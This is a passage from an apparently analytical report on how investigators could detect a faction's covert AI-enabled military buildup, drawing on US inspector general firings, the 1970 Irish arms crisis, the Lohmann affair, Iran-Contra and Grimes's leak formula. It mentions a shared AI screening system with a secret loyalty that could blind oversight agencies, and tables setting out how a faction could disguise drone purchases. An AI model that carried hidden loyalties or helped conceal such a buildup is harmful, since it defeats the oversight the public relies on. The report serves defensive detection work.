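| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 40% |

Adding more watchdogs under the same official helps little. If c is 50 percent, adding a hundred would raise the total to at most 70 percent, while adding one outside his control would raise it to 78 percent.

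An analyst can use the same numbers to work out how far a year without reports should lower the suspicion that a buildup is under way. Suppose the suspicion starts at 5 percent and watchdogs never raise false alarms. If four watchdogs report nothing for a year and all of them are independent, the suspicion should fall to about 0.7 percent. If only one was free to report, it should fall only to about 3 percent. In that case, an analyst who treated all four as independent without checking who controls them would underestimate the risk more than fourfold.

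This model is crude, and most of its simplifications overstate the watchdogs' chances of noticing the buildup. It assumes they look in different places. If all four rely on the same procurement database, an official who controls the database can mislead them all without controlling any of them. AI could make this problem more common if several agencies screened their records with the same system, because a flaw or a secret loyalty in that system could make them all miss the same purchases. The model also assumes each watchdog has a fresh chance of noticing the buildup every year. But a watchdog that missed it in the first year because it had no access will probably miss it in the second for the same reason.

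### Dismissals of US inspectors general

The United States is a good test case for the five questions because its oversight bodies have changed a great deal since January 2025 and much of the evidence is public. None of these changes is evidence of a covert military buildup. Presidents and ministers have ordinary reasons to replace officials and reorganise offices, and the administration has given some reasons for these changes.

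On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the one for the Defense Department, as Shane (2025) reported in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*. Eight of them later sued. Each of the eight had received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to AccessWDUN (2025), a local news site. Trump dismissed all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. Agency heads then cut off the dismissed officials' access to buildings, networks and devices, according to Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a summary of the lawsuit.

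Trump told reporters that such dismissals were common. Ronald Reagan did remove all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he later rehired some. But Congress has since required the president to give it 30 days' notice and, under a 2022 amendment, detailed reasons specific to each case. Law & Crime reports that the judge in the lawsuit traced this amendment to Trump's first term, when he removed inspectors general and cited only a loss of confidence.

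The judge, Ana Reyes, ruled in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law, which she called "obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025). She still refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, and she did not consider losing 30 days' work an irreparable harm. The State of Florida (2025) and 19 other states had filed a brief supporting the administration. The case was still open in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions.

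American inspectors general therefore have little protection from a president who is willing to lose a lawsuit. The notice period may still be useful to an investigator, because an inspector general with 30 days left can brief Congress on unfinished inquiries, which may not be possible for one who loses network access overnight.

The Supreme Court has since widened the president's power over other agencies. In June 2026 it allowed Trump to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and the heads of similar agencies, without cause, according to *Supreme Court expands Trump's power to fire officials at independent agencies* (Birle, 2026). The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. An agency that passed the dismissal test in May could fail it in July even if its staff and founding law had not changed, so investigators should not rely on an old assessment.

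Some new inspectors general came from the departments they now inspect. Cheryl Mason was senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before Trump made her that department's watchdog, as Katz and Alms (2026) reported in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. She may turn out to be rigorous, but staff might reasonably hesitate to bring her a complaint about the secretary.

### Money, staff and complaints

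The inspectors general are also producing less. Katz and Alms found that cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than they averaged in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Newhouse's *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (2026) cites figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, showing that the average office had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024. A long government shutdown in late 2025 probably explains some of the missing reports, and much of the federal government was losing staff at the time. The figures don't show that anyone singled out the watchdogs, but a smaller office will probably detect less, whatever the motive for shrinking it.

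In 2025 the administration also put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government (Newhouse, *Who watches the watchdogs?*, 2026). The White House budget office accused inspectors general of having become partisan. One acting inspector general, however, said it was the best time to be in the profession because of the attention to fraud (Newhouse, *Despite firings, acting IG says it’s “the best time to be in…”*, 2026). That may well be true for an office that looks for cheating contractors, but it is less reassuring for one that might have to investigate a minister.

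In the autumn of 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how the Pentagon handles complaints. He told senior officers that people had turned the inspector general process into a weapon, and that weak or malicious complaints had held up careers for years. He promised an end to frivolous, repeated and anonymous complaints, and his new rules set a deadline of about a week for deciding whether a complaint was credible. Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers.

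Slow investigations harm innocent officers, so Hegseth's complaint has some merit. But a technician who notices that a batch of drones takes orders from the wrong office would probably want to stay anonymous, and may have only one odd fact to report. An investigator with a week to judge whether the report is credible could easily dismiss it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the American intelligence agencies, so it is well placed to combine fragments that different services have noticed. In June 2026 its acting director removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The administration had argued since 2025 that the office was bloated, and new directors often bring in their own people. Losing career staff hurts detection more than losing political appointees, because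 career staff are more likely to remember what a normal programme looks like.

### Who oversees military AI

The Pentagon has an office for Responsible AI, its programme for making military AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. In February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The finding comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI that February.

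GAO also found that the department's main forum for discussing Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define how the forum should work and to deal with the staff shortage.

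The office that runs the programme has also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief reported to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. That puts AI oversight under an official whose job is to develop new technology. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy made speed the priority, so the empty posts may reflect neglect more than a wish to avoid scrutiny.

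The whole AI office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered the government to use that term for AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only two of its leaders, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven, the Pentagon's main software for command and intelligence. The department said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. A former Pentagon official told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that the name of the person who runs Maven is not a minor detail. An outside investigator would need such names to work out who answers to whom.

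### Watchdogs that still publish

In September 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, published a report on the war with Iran that contradicted the administration. Trump had nominated him and Hegseth had endorsed him. Hegseth and other officials had denied that the war was causing a munitions shortage, but the report, citing the Pentagon's own acquisition office, described "strategic inventory shortfalls". It also confirmed that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at American bases. Trump called the claim about munitions mostly fake news.

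*Inspectors General Live!* (2026), by Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former Justice Department official, explains why the report appeared. Congress requires inspectors general to report every quarter on overseas military operations that last more than 60 days, so Moring had a duty to write it. In 2019 Trump told the acting defence secretary to stop an earlier series of these reports. The acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, replied that the law required him to publish them, and he kept doing so. The White House later pushed Fine out, but his successors continued the series.

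Hegseth might have tried to block Moring's report on national security grounds, although Goldsmith doubts that Hegseth's authority clearly covered it. If he had, he and Moring would both have had to tell Congress. This kind of reporting requirement is useful for any watchdog, because a minister who interferes creates a second warning.

Moring's report is strong evidence on the fifth question because it concerned weapons stocks and a minister had publicly denied its contents. But the law that protected it covers acknowledged wars, and its quarterly deadline would not force an inspector general to write about a programme he had never heard of.

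Three of these bodies compare as follows:

| Question | Pentagon inspector general | GAO | Pentagon Responsible AI office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss its head? | The president, after notice to Congress | Congress | The department's leaders |
| Who funds it? | Congress, through its own budget line | Congress | The department |
| Where does its information come from? | Complaints and department records, some of which the secretary can withhold | Records and interviews, mostly from the agency under audit | Other Pentagon offices |
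| Whom may it tell? | The secretary, Congress and often the public | Congress and often the public | Its superiors |
| Has it published anything unwelcome? | Munitions shortages, September 2026 | Empty AI oversight posts, October 2026 | Public criticism is not its job |

GAO does best on this test, but its weakness is getting information. Its auditors learned from Pentagon officials that the AI forum had stopped meeting, and officials who were hiding a programme would be less forthcoming. The courts are still working too, as Reyes showed when she ruled against the president, but they can't act until someone brings a case.

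### Ireland's rival intelligence services in 1970

A rival service inside the state may notice what the formal watchdogs miss. This is one reason for counterbalancing, but it failed in South Korea because the commands all answered to the same president. In Ireland in 1970, however, the police caught an attempt to import arms that involved an army intelligence officer and, allegedly, two ministers.

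Riots in Northern Ireland in August 1969 drove many Catholic families from their homes. The Irish government in Dublin set aside £100,000 for relief and put the finance minister, Charles Haughey, in charge of the money. Meanwhile, Captain James Kelly of Irish army intelligence was meeting northern nationalists who wanted guns to defend their districts. Some of them belonged to the IRA, an illegal republican army. Over the next few months, Kelly tried to buy pistols and ammunition in continental Europe, partly with money from the relief fund.

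The Special Branch of the Irish police was also watching the IRA. It answered to the Department of Justice, while Kelly's service answered to the Department of Defence. The Special Branch's own informants reported a meeting between Kelly and republicans in October 1969. In April 1970 it learned that a cargo of arms was due to arrive by air from Vienna, and police surrounded Dublin Airport. According to Peter Berry, the senior civil servant at the Department of Justice, Haughey telephoned him to ask whether the cargo could pass if it went straight to the North. Berry answered that the police would seize it, and the plotters cancelled the flight.

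The Special Branch did well on the first and third questions because it had a different minister and its own sources. Its difficulty was whom it could tell. Berry later wrote that he had told the prime minister, Jack Lynch, about Kelly's meeting in October 1969. Lynch maintained that he first heard of the attempted import on 20 April 1970. Even then he took more than two weeks to act, partly, he said, because Haughey was in hospital. On 5 May the leader of the opposition, Liam Cosgrave, confronted him with an anonymous tip written on police notepaper. Lynch dismissed Haughey and the agriculture minister, Neil Blaney, early the next morning. The tip suggests that someone in the police doubted that the official channel would be enough.

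A judge discharged Blaney in July, and in October a jury acquitted the remaining defendants, Haughey, Captain Kelly and two other men. Kelly argued that the defence minister, James Gibbons, had known of the import and approved it, which would have made it legal. Colonel Michael Hefferon, who had been Kelly's superior as head of army intelligence, gave evidence supporting him. Gibbons admitted that Kelly had told him about the plan but denied authorising it. Haughey said he had not known the cargo was weapons.

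Historians still disagree about who authorised what. Michael Heney argues in *The Arms Crisis of 1970* (2020) that there was never a plot against the government, while others think that Haughey and Blaney were pursuing a private policy without Lynch's knowledge. The guns were not meant for seizing power in Dublin, so this was not a faction's covert buildup in the full sense. The police found the shipment within months, but its legality is still unsettled more than fifty years later.

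### What counterbalancing does to the risk of a coup

The political scientist Erica De Bruin, whose work on small coups Forethought used, tested counterbalancing statistically in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) and in the book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She assembled data on about 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and recorded which ones operated outside the regular army's command, such as presidential guards and militarised police. She compared how often soldiers attempted coups, and how often those attempts succeeded, in countries with and without such forces.

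Coups are common enough for this kind of comparison. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. De Bruin found that attempts were less likely to succeed where a rival force existed. She argues that members of a rival force have reason to resist because they stand to lose their position if the army takes over. But she did not find that rival forces deterred officers from attempting coups.

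Creating a new rival force was associated with a higher risk of a coup attempt in the following year. De Bruin argues that regular officers resent losing money and status and may attempt a coup before the new force is ready. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment outside the army's command, and the officers who overthrew him in February 1966 listed it among their grievances. The guard fought back at his compound but surrendered the same day.

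These are correlations, and rulers don't create guards at random. A president may set up a guard in response to rumours of a coup, so the guard and a coup attempt the next year could have the same cause. This would make new forces look more dangerous than they are. But the finding about success is harder to explain this way, since rulers who expect trouble should, if anything, have faced more capable plotters.

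A bigger problem for detection is that De Bruin studied how rulers survive coups. The rival forces in her study usually protect the ruler from the army, but here the ruler may be the suspect, so a presidential guard would be a poor place to report the buildup. Her data also measure whether armed units resist a coup once it has begun, which is a different skill from noticing preparations months earlier. The Irish Special Branch needed informants and its own minister, not the strength to defeat the army.

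A government that wants an internal check therefore looks safer strengthening an existing police or audit service than creating another armed one. If it does create a new force, the most dangerous period is probably the first year, when officers already resent the force but it cannot yet defend anyone. AI could shorten that period, because a ruler could buy drones faster than he could recruit and train a regiment. A faction would also have a respectable explanation for its own AI-directed guard, which it could present as a counterweight to a disloyal army.

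## Following money and purchases the faction cannot fully hide

A faction that controls the state's auditors does not control every record of its purchases. When it buys a motor or a machine, the seller keeps an invoice, two banks record the payment, and the carrier keeps a shipping document. If the goods cross a border, a foreign customs office also has a declaration. The faction can order an auditor to close a file, but it would have to bribe or deceive each of the other record holders separately, and some of them are outside its authority.

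A front company can conceal a buyer's name by hiding who really owns or funds the business. But it has to behave like a real company, which creates more records. It files accounts, pays staff and taxes, and holds shareholders' meetings. Any lender will want to be repaid, and any outside shareholders will want to know why the company is losing money.

An investigator can test such a company with simple subtraction:

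unexplained money = spending + increase in cash − sales − known loans and investment

If an engineering firm spends $12 million in a year, sells goods for $5 million, borrows $2 million and ends the year with as much cash as it had at the start, somebody has given it the other $5 million. The money may come from an owner willing to accept losses, since many young technology firms lose money for years, but a genuine firm can usually name that owner.

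Journalists and investigators have used records like these to investigate two secret military programmes, one in Germany in the 1920s and one in the United States in the 1980s. The officials behind them hid military spending from their legislatures, though they were not trying to seize power at home.

### The Lohmann affair

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to a small navy after the First World War and banned it from having submarines or military aircraft. German officers soon began to evade these limits. In early 1923 Admiral Paul Behnke, the navy's commander, gave control of its secret funds to Captain Walter Lohmann, a logistics specialist and the son of a shipping director. Behnke and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, seem to have let him spend the money as he liked, according to *The Lohmann Affair*, a CIA historical article declassified in 1993.

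A subcommittee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, later traced 19.7 million marks of income, about $4.7 million at the time. *Der Bericht des Lohmann-Ausschusses* (1928), in the regional newspaper Karlsruher Zeitung, lists where the money came from. About 10 million marks came from the Ruhr fund, which parliament had approved when France occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The defence ministry passed this money to the navy without telling the cabinet. Lohmann borrowed another 6.95 million from banks in 1926, and most of the rest came from the regular navy budget and unspent money for bringing home prisoners of war.

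The CIA article adds a far larger sum, at least $25 million from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered scrapped. The subcommittee found only 182,000 marks from ship sales, but it established nothing about income before 1923, so the larger sum may have arrived earlier or may be wrong. The CIA article also mentions one inspector, chosen by Lohmann, who could check the bookkeeping but not question the spending, but the subcommittee found that nobody had ever audited the fund.

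Much of the money bought useful military work. Lohmann subsidised a submarine design bureau that three German shipyards ran in the Netherlands. The bureau kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz, and in 1926 Lohmann helped arrange for a shipyard in Cádiz, Spain, to build one of its designs. He supported the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach, and bought another company to test "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. He also financed a flying service that trained a dozen young naval officers a year.

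By about 1926 the secret funds were running low, and Lohmann tried to replace them with business profits. He backed one company that hoped to raise sunken ships by encasing them in ice and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. His Berliner Bacon Company, which was bankrupt by mid-1927, was supposed to win the British bacon market from the Danes, and he thought its refrigerated ships could carry troops in wartime.

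### How a film company exposed Lohmann

Lohmann's largest commercial failure was Phoebus, the third-largest film producer in Germany. He gave it money on condition that it made patriotic films, and he hoped to use its foreign offices for spying. Phoebus also paid a friend of his, Else Ektimov, 1,000 marks a month for a job that involved no work. Investigators concluded that he had taken none of the secret money for himself.

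By August 1927 he had put about 2.8 million marks into Phoebus through loans and share purchases, according to the government report summarised in Karlsruher Zeitung's *Der Phöbusbericht im Haushaltsausschuß* (1928). He had also arranged state guarantees for bank loans of 3 million, 3.5 million and 920,000 marks. The total was about 10.2 million marks, or some $2.4 million, for a company with a capital of roughly $1 million.

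He deceived his superiors to get the guarantees. In March 1926 he told the finance minister that American investors would take over Phoebus unless the state backed the first loan. He added that Lignose, a raw film maker, would cover any loss, but he had secretly promised Lignose that it would never have to pay. In 1927 he signed the papers for the other two loans himself without telling his superiors.

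Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the liberal newspaper Berliner Tageblatt, was following the decline of the German film industry. Phoebus was in such trouble in 1927 that it failed to hold its annual shareholders' meeting or publish accounts, yet it stayed in business. By mid-July Wenkel suspected Phoebus had official support. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust in 1926 and who knew about Lohmann, Ektimov and the guaranteed loans. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August.

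Wenkel needed both the finances and the informant. From the missing accounts he could infer that someone was paying Phoebus's bills, but not who. Isenburg could name Lohmann, but he apparently spoke out of spite, and he would have been easier to dismiss if the company had not been visibly in financial trouble.

### What stayed hidden, and what continued

Wenkel had found the secret fund but wrongly thought the navy was using it to strengthen the political right. His articles mentioned a subsidy to a boatyard and Lohmann's links with the Berliner Bankverein, a bank in which Lohmann had bought a controlling interest in 1925. Lohmann used the bank to pay for most of his projects, so anyone who had followed that lead could have uncovered the submarines and aircraft too. The bank's private shareholders were already angry about its losses and might well have talked.

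Chancellor Wilhelm Marx's government acted first, suspending Lohmann, pressuring the Berliner Tageblatt and asking party leaders to keep quiet. Reporting the weapons directly would have been more dangerous than reporting a film company's debts, because journalists who wrote about illegal rearmament faced treason charges (Tscheu, 2026, *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*).

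The banks still wanted their money, and the government had to ask the Reichstag for a special appropriation to pay off the Phoebus loans, which gave parliament a reason to investigate. In March 1928 the government handed over a shortened version of an internal report, which newspapers of nearly every party called inadequate, according to Karlsruher Zeitung. The subcommittee then put the total cost to the state at 25.9 million marks and declined responsibility for any gaps in its findings.

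Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, correctly told the Reichstag that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also said that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a plan to attack the Soviet Union, and the mainstream press ignored him. Foreign newspapers missed the treaty violations. According to the CIA article, the British and French governments probably chose to overlook them.

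Gessler and Admiral Hans Zenker, Behnke's successor, resigned over the scandal. Lohmann had to retire on a reduced pension, but the government did not court-martial him, partly because a trial might have revealed the weapons.

Germany's secret rearmament continued and became better organised. The cabinet set up a commission of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office to approve all secret military projects. The navy put its secret money under an ordinary budget officer who could not start projects of his own. Annual spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The German military historian Scherff writes in the outline *History of the German Navy 1919-1939* that the work after 1928 had the government's tacit approval but took place without the legislature's knowledge. After Hitler came to power in 1933, the secret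 budget grew greatly and the government dispensed with the commission, according to Schuessler's secret naval publication *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937).

The exposure therefore ended the bacon and film businesses but not the submarine work. Lohmann was discovered because he ran short of official money and turned to commercial lenders. His successors had a steadier budget and did not need a film company, and no journalist exposed them in the same way.

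### Iran-Contra

In October 1984 the US Congress banned the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies involved in intelligence from giving military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy, continued the aid through a private network called the Enterprise. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, directed it. Richard Secord, a retired air force general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman, ran its companies. The Enterprise had cargo planes, pilots, a ship, an airstrip in Costa Rica and Swiss bank accounts in the names of at least eleven companies.

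The network had two main sources of money. President Ronald Reagan's officials raised $34 million for the Contras from foreign governments, mostly Saudi Arabia, though not all of it passed through the Enterprise. The administration was also secretly selling missiles to Iran, despite its own arms embargo, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. The Enterprise charged Iran much more for the missiles than it paid the Pentagon. In total, more than $47.6 million went into the Enterprise's Swiss accounts. Congressional investigators calculated that it made about $16 million from the Iranian sales and spent only about $3.8 million of that on the Contras.

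One of the companies bought nearly $8 million of weapons through a dealer in Portugal, using certificates that falsely named the Guatemalan army as the buyer. In the United States, North and two fundraisers collected money for weapons through a tax-exempt charity. Lawrence Walsh, the court-appointed prosecutor who served as Independent Counsel, pointed out in his final report that buying weapons is not a charitable activity under American tax law. The donors' tax deductions therefore gave prosecutors a separate offence to investigate.

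Congress asked about the network long before it became public. In 1985, after newspapers had named North, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured committee chairmen in writing that his staff had obeyed the law. In August 1986 North told members of the House Intelligence Committee that he gave the Contras no military advice, and they dropped their inquiry. His superior, Admiral John Poindexter, sent him a message saying "Well done." The committee had the legal power to demand documents but relied on North's word instead.

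### A cargo plane and a Lebanese magazine

On 5 October 1986 a Nicaraguan soldier shot down one of the network's planes with a shoulder-launched missile. Three of the crew died, but the fourth, Eugene Hasenfus, parachuted out and told his captors he believed he was working for the CIA. The Nicaraguans found flight logs and company identity cards in the wreckage. Reporters later obtained Salvadoran telephone records showing calls from the crews' safe houses to North's office.

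Officials denied responsibility. Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state, and two senior CIA officers, Clair George and Alan Fiers, gave congressional committees false or incomplete accounts of what they knew. Meanwhile, Poindexter got the attorney general to delay an FBI inquiry into Southern Air Transport, the airline that serviced the planes. McFarlane, Abrams and Fiers later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and a jury convicted George of lying to it. President George H. W. Bush pardoned all four.

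The Iranian half of the operation came out separately on 3 November, when the Lebanese magazine Ash-Shiraa reported that McFarlane had secretly visited Tehran and that the United States had been selling Iran arms. Aides to the attorney general then searched North's files for documents about the sales and found a memo on sending the proceeds to the Contras. The administration announced this in late November, as the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* recounts.

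Investigators used financial records to prove how the network worked, although the records had not exposed it. In December 1986 the Swiss government froze sixteen accounts holding $7.8 million, according to the Independent Counsel's *U.S. Efforts To Recover the Enterprise Funds*. Getting the account records took much longer because Secord, Hakim and an Iranian arms broker challenged their release. Eleven months later a source familiar with the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the lack of these records had been "a gaping hole in the investigation". Walsh also gave the Enterprise's Swiss financial manager immunity so that he would explain the accounts.

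The Swiss had frozen the money at the request of the US Justice Department. If a faction controlled the justice ministry, the ministry would not send such a request, and an investigator would have to persuade foreign prosecutors to open their own case. They might base it on false customs papers or money laundering, which they can pursue without proving anything about a coup.

In October 1986 the New York businessman Roy Furmark warned that people who had financed the Iranian sales might expose the operation unless they got their money back. The Enterprise still had about $6.1 million at the time. Like Lohmann's banks, these financiers had a reason to talk because they had lost money, even though they had no interest in defending the law.

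### Financial and procurement checks

The two cases suggest several checks that an investigator could make without help from the suspects' own auditors.

| What to look for | Example | Who outside the faction may have the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insolvent firm that survives | Phoebus published no accounts but kept getting loans | Lenders, minority shareholders, company registries | A patient owner, or an open state rescue |
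| State guarantees missing from the budget | Lohmann signed for two loans in the state's name | The lending banks | Emergency help for an industry |
| Suppliers paid from odd accounts | Swiss shell companies paid for the Contras' weapons | The supplier and its bank | A broker paying for a customer |
| Goods with no matching unit | Guatemala's army never received the weapons certified for it | Arms dealers and export regulators | Reserve stocks, or a lawful secret unit |
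| Foreign customs or insurance papers that contradict the official story | The Contras' arms left Portugal with false certificates | Customs offices, carriers, insurers | Clerical errors, vague descriptions |

One check alone is of little use. In an invented example, 10,000 firms supply a defence ministry, 3 percent of them look insolvent but survive, and 5 percent receive money from accounts with no obvious connection to the ministry. The first check would flag 300 firms, nearly all of them innocent. If the two signs are unrelated among honest firms, only about 15 would show both, few enough to investigate individually. In practice the signs are probably related, since a firm in trouble takes money from wherever it can, so the list would be longer.

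Public accounts, lawsuits by creditors and documents held by foreign suppliers are safer places to start an inquiry than domestic banks. In most countries banks report suspicious payments to a government financial intelligence unit. If the faction controls that unit, an investigator who begins by questioning a domestic bank could warn the suspects.

Investigators can use AI to compare millions of invoices, company filings and shipping documents, work that Wenkel had to do by hand for one company. The faction could also use AI to give a front company believable correspondence and consistent accounts, but it would have more trouble inventing a customer whom an investigator could visit or a bank balance that the bank would confirm.

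### What an AI-directed force would have to buy

Replacing soldiers with machines removes much of the payroll, which leaves fewer wages and pensions to trace, but it adds purchases of hardware.

| Purchase | Who else handles it | How a faction could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Foreign factories and distributors | Buy common models, or use government data centres |
| Motors | Mostly Chinese manufacturers | Add them to a lawful drone contractor's orders |
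| Batteries | Mostly Asian cell makers, and freight companies | Order packs that also fit civilian products |
| Explosives | Licensed plants, often under state control | Take them from military stocks |
| Factory machines | Specialist builders, many in Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Use an arsenal's existing production lines |

How useful these records are depends on the size of the force. A force of 2,000 small drones with four motors each would need 8,000 motors. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, which would use 36,000 motors if they also averaged four each. The faction's whole order would then be less than a quarter of what Ukraine uses in a day, and a manufacturer would have little reason to remember it. At one kilogram per drone, the force would also need two tonnes of explosives, which is very little for a national army.

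Batteries may leave a longer trail than motors. Batteries lose capacity with age, so a force that stays hidden for years needs replacements. Carriers also require shippers to declare lithium batteries as dangerous goods. A faction can describe them as packs for civilian products, but then there has to be a civilian business that plausibly uses them.

Factory machines are the hardest purchase to disguise. A plant that made weapons without workers would need a lot of equipment, much of it specialised, and the manufacturers often install and maintain it themselves. As an export control measure, some Japanese machine tools lock if moved, and only the manufacturer can unlock them. A foreign company may therefore learn that a machine has left the address on its order. A faction that equipped a palace guard with finished drones would avoid this problem.

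### What a lawful secret budget would cover

A faction with access to a classified budget may not need front companies. In the United States, the defence secretary can restrict reports on the most sensitive programmes to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, as few as eight legislators in total. Accounting rules adopted in 2018 also let agencies alter their published accounts to protect classified information. Such a budget could pay for explosives, test ranges and the use of existing factories, and a commercial contractor could order the motors and batteries without knowing what they were for.

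Elsewhere, legislators may have no oversight of the money at all, as with Montesinos's unsupervised budget in Peru and the secret "Delta" accounts of Brazil's nuclear programme. Even open military accounts can be too disorderly to reveal much. The Pentagon failed each of its first seven annual audits, which began in 2018, so a mismatch between its records and its stocks is quite ordinary.

Much of Lohmann's money was lawful at first. Karlsruher Zeitung reported that the Reichstag subcommittee accepted the Ruhr fund as properly voted money but ruled that the defence ministry should not have removed it from the budget department's control. The subcommittee objected more strongly to the loans and guarantees, which nobody in parliament had approved. A faction that stayed within an approved sum and changed only what the money was for would give an auditor much less to object to.

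When the money is lawful, an investigator can learn more by following the goods. Motors, computers and machine tools usually carry serial numbers, and the manufacturer knows which ones it shipped. A legislator or auditor with clearance can ask which unit received them and send someone to count them. If a contractor delivered 2,000 drones and the listed units have 400, the ministry has to account for the other 1,600. Combat losses or a lawful secret unit may explain the gap, and someone with clearance can check that explanation too. A faction could defeat the check by assigning every drone to a real unit under a loyal commander, because the count would then match the paperwork.

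## How many insiders must know, and when they talk

A faction can make its paperwork match its stock of drones, but the clerks and storekeepers who filled in the forms still know what they did. Any of them could tell an outsider. Whether anyone does depends largely on how many people know the secret, how long they have to keep it and how likely each of them is to talk.

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) put these quantities into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test popular claims such as a faked moon landing, which would have required a huge number of people to keep quiet. The same formula gives a rough idea of how much protection a state loses when machines replace people who might have talked.

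### Grimes's formula

For a secret kept by a constant number of people, the formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L is the chance that the secret comes out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each person reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident.

If each person has a chance p of leaking in a given year, the chance that all N stay silent that year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats the latter as a yearly rate of exposure and uses the exponential function, exp, to convert it into a chance of exposure over t years.

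Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in the equations for groups whose size changes. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which makes no sense. The corrected version adds up the rates over time, so the chance can only rise. For a group of constant size, both versions give the formula above.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. The best known is PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it, that it stayed secret for six years, and that the chance of exposure by then was 50 percent. Solving the formula for p gives 0.00000409, or about 4 in a million per person per year.

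The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, gives almost the same figure, based on 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI gives 245 in a million, based on 500 people and six years. Grimes used the lowest of the three to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years if p is 4.09 in a million | Chance if p is 245 in a million |
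|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% |

In the left-hand column, even 10,000 people would have a better than 80 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years, which gives little support to the common belief that somebody always talks.

### What changes when machines replace the staff

Suppose a faction would need 10,000 people to build and run its force, and machines replace 9,900 of them. The chance that an insider exposes the buildup within five years drops from 18 percent to 0.2 percent on the low estimate of p, and from near certainty to 11 percent on the high estimate. AI could also shorten the project. If the remaining 100 people had to stay silent for only one year, the chance would be about 0.04 percent on the low estimate and 2 percent on the high one.

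Automation could also raise or lower p. A faction can vet every member of a team of ten, pay them all well and quickly work out who talked. But each of the ten understands far more of the project than one storekeeper among thousands, and can probably get better evidence. A faction that replaces thousands of workers with machines also creates thousands of former employees who have a grievance and know something about the work. Grimes thought that removing conspirators quickly would spread panic among the rest and make them more likely to talk.

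The formula covers only leaks by insiders. N excludes the motor suppliers, bankers and freight companies that handle a faction's purchases, and they are still involved even if the faction automates its own workforce.

### How far to trust the numbers

All three secrets in Grimes's sample came out. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the true p may be lower. Grimes acknowledged this but thought his generous staff numbers more than made up for it.

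Those staff numbers are also a problem, because most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the same calculation gives a p of about 123 in a million, thirty times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Applying the formula to a suspected buildup raises the same difficulty with N, which should include only people who know enough to give the secret away. For example, a mechanic who services drones for a palace guard may not know that the guard is unlawful.

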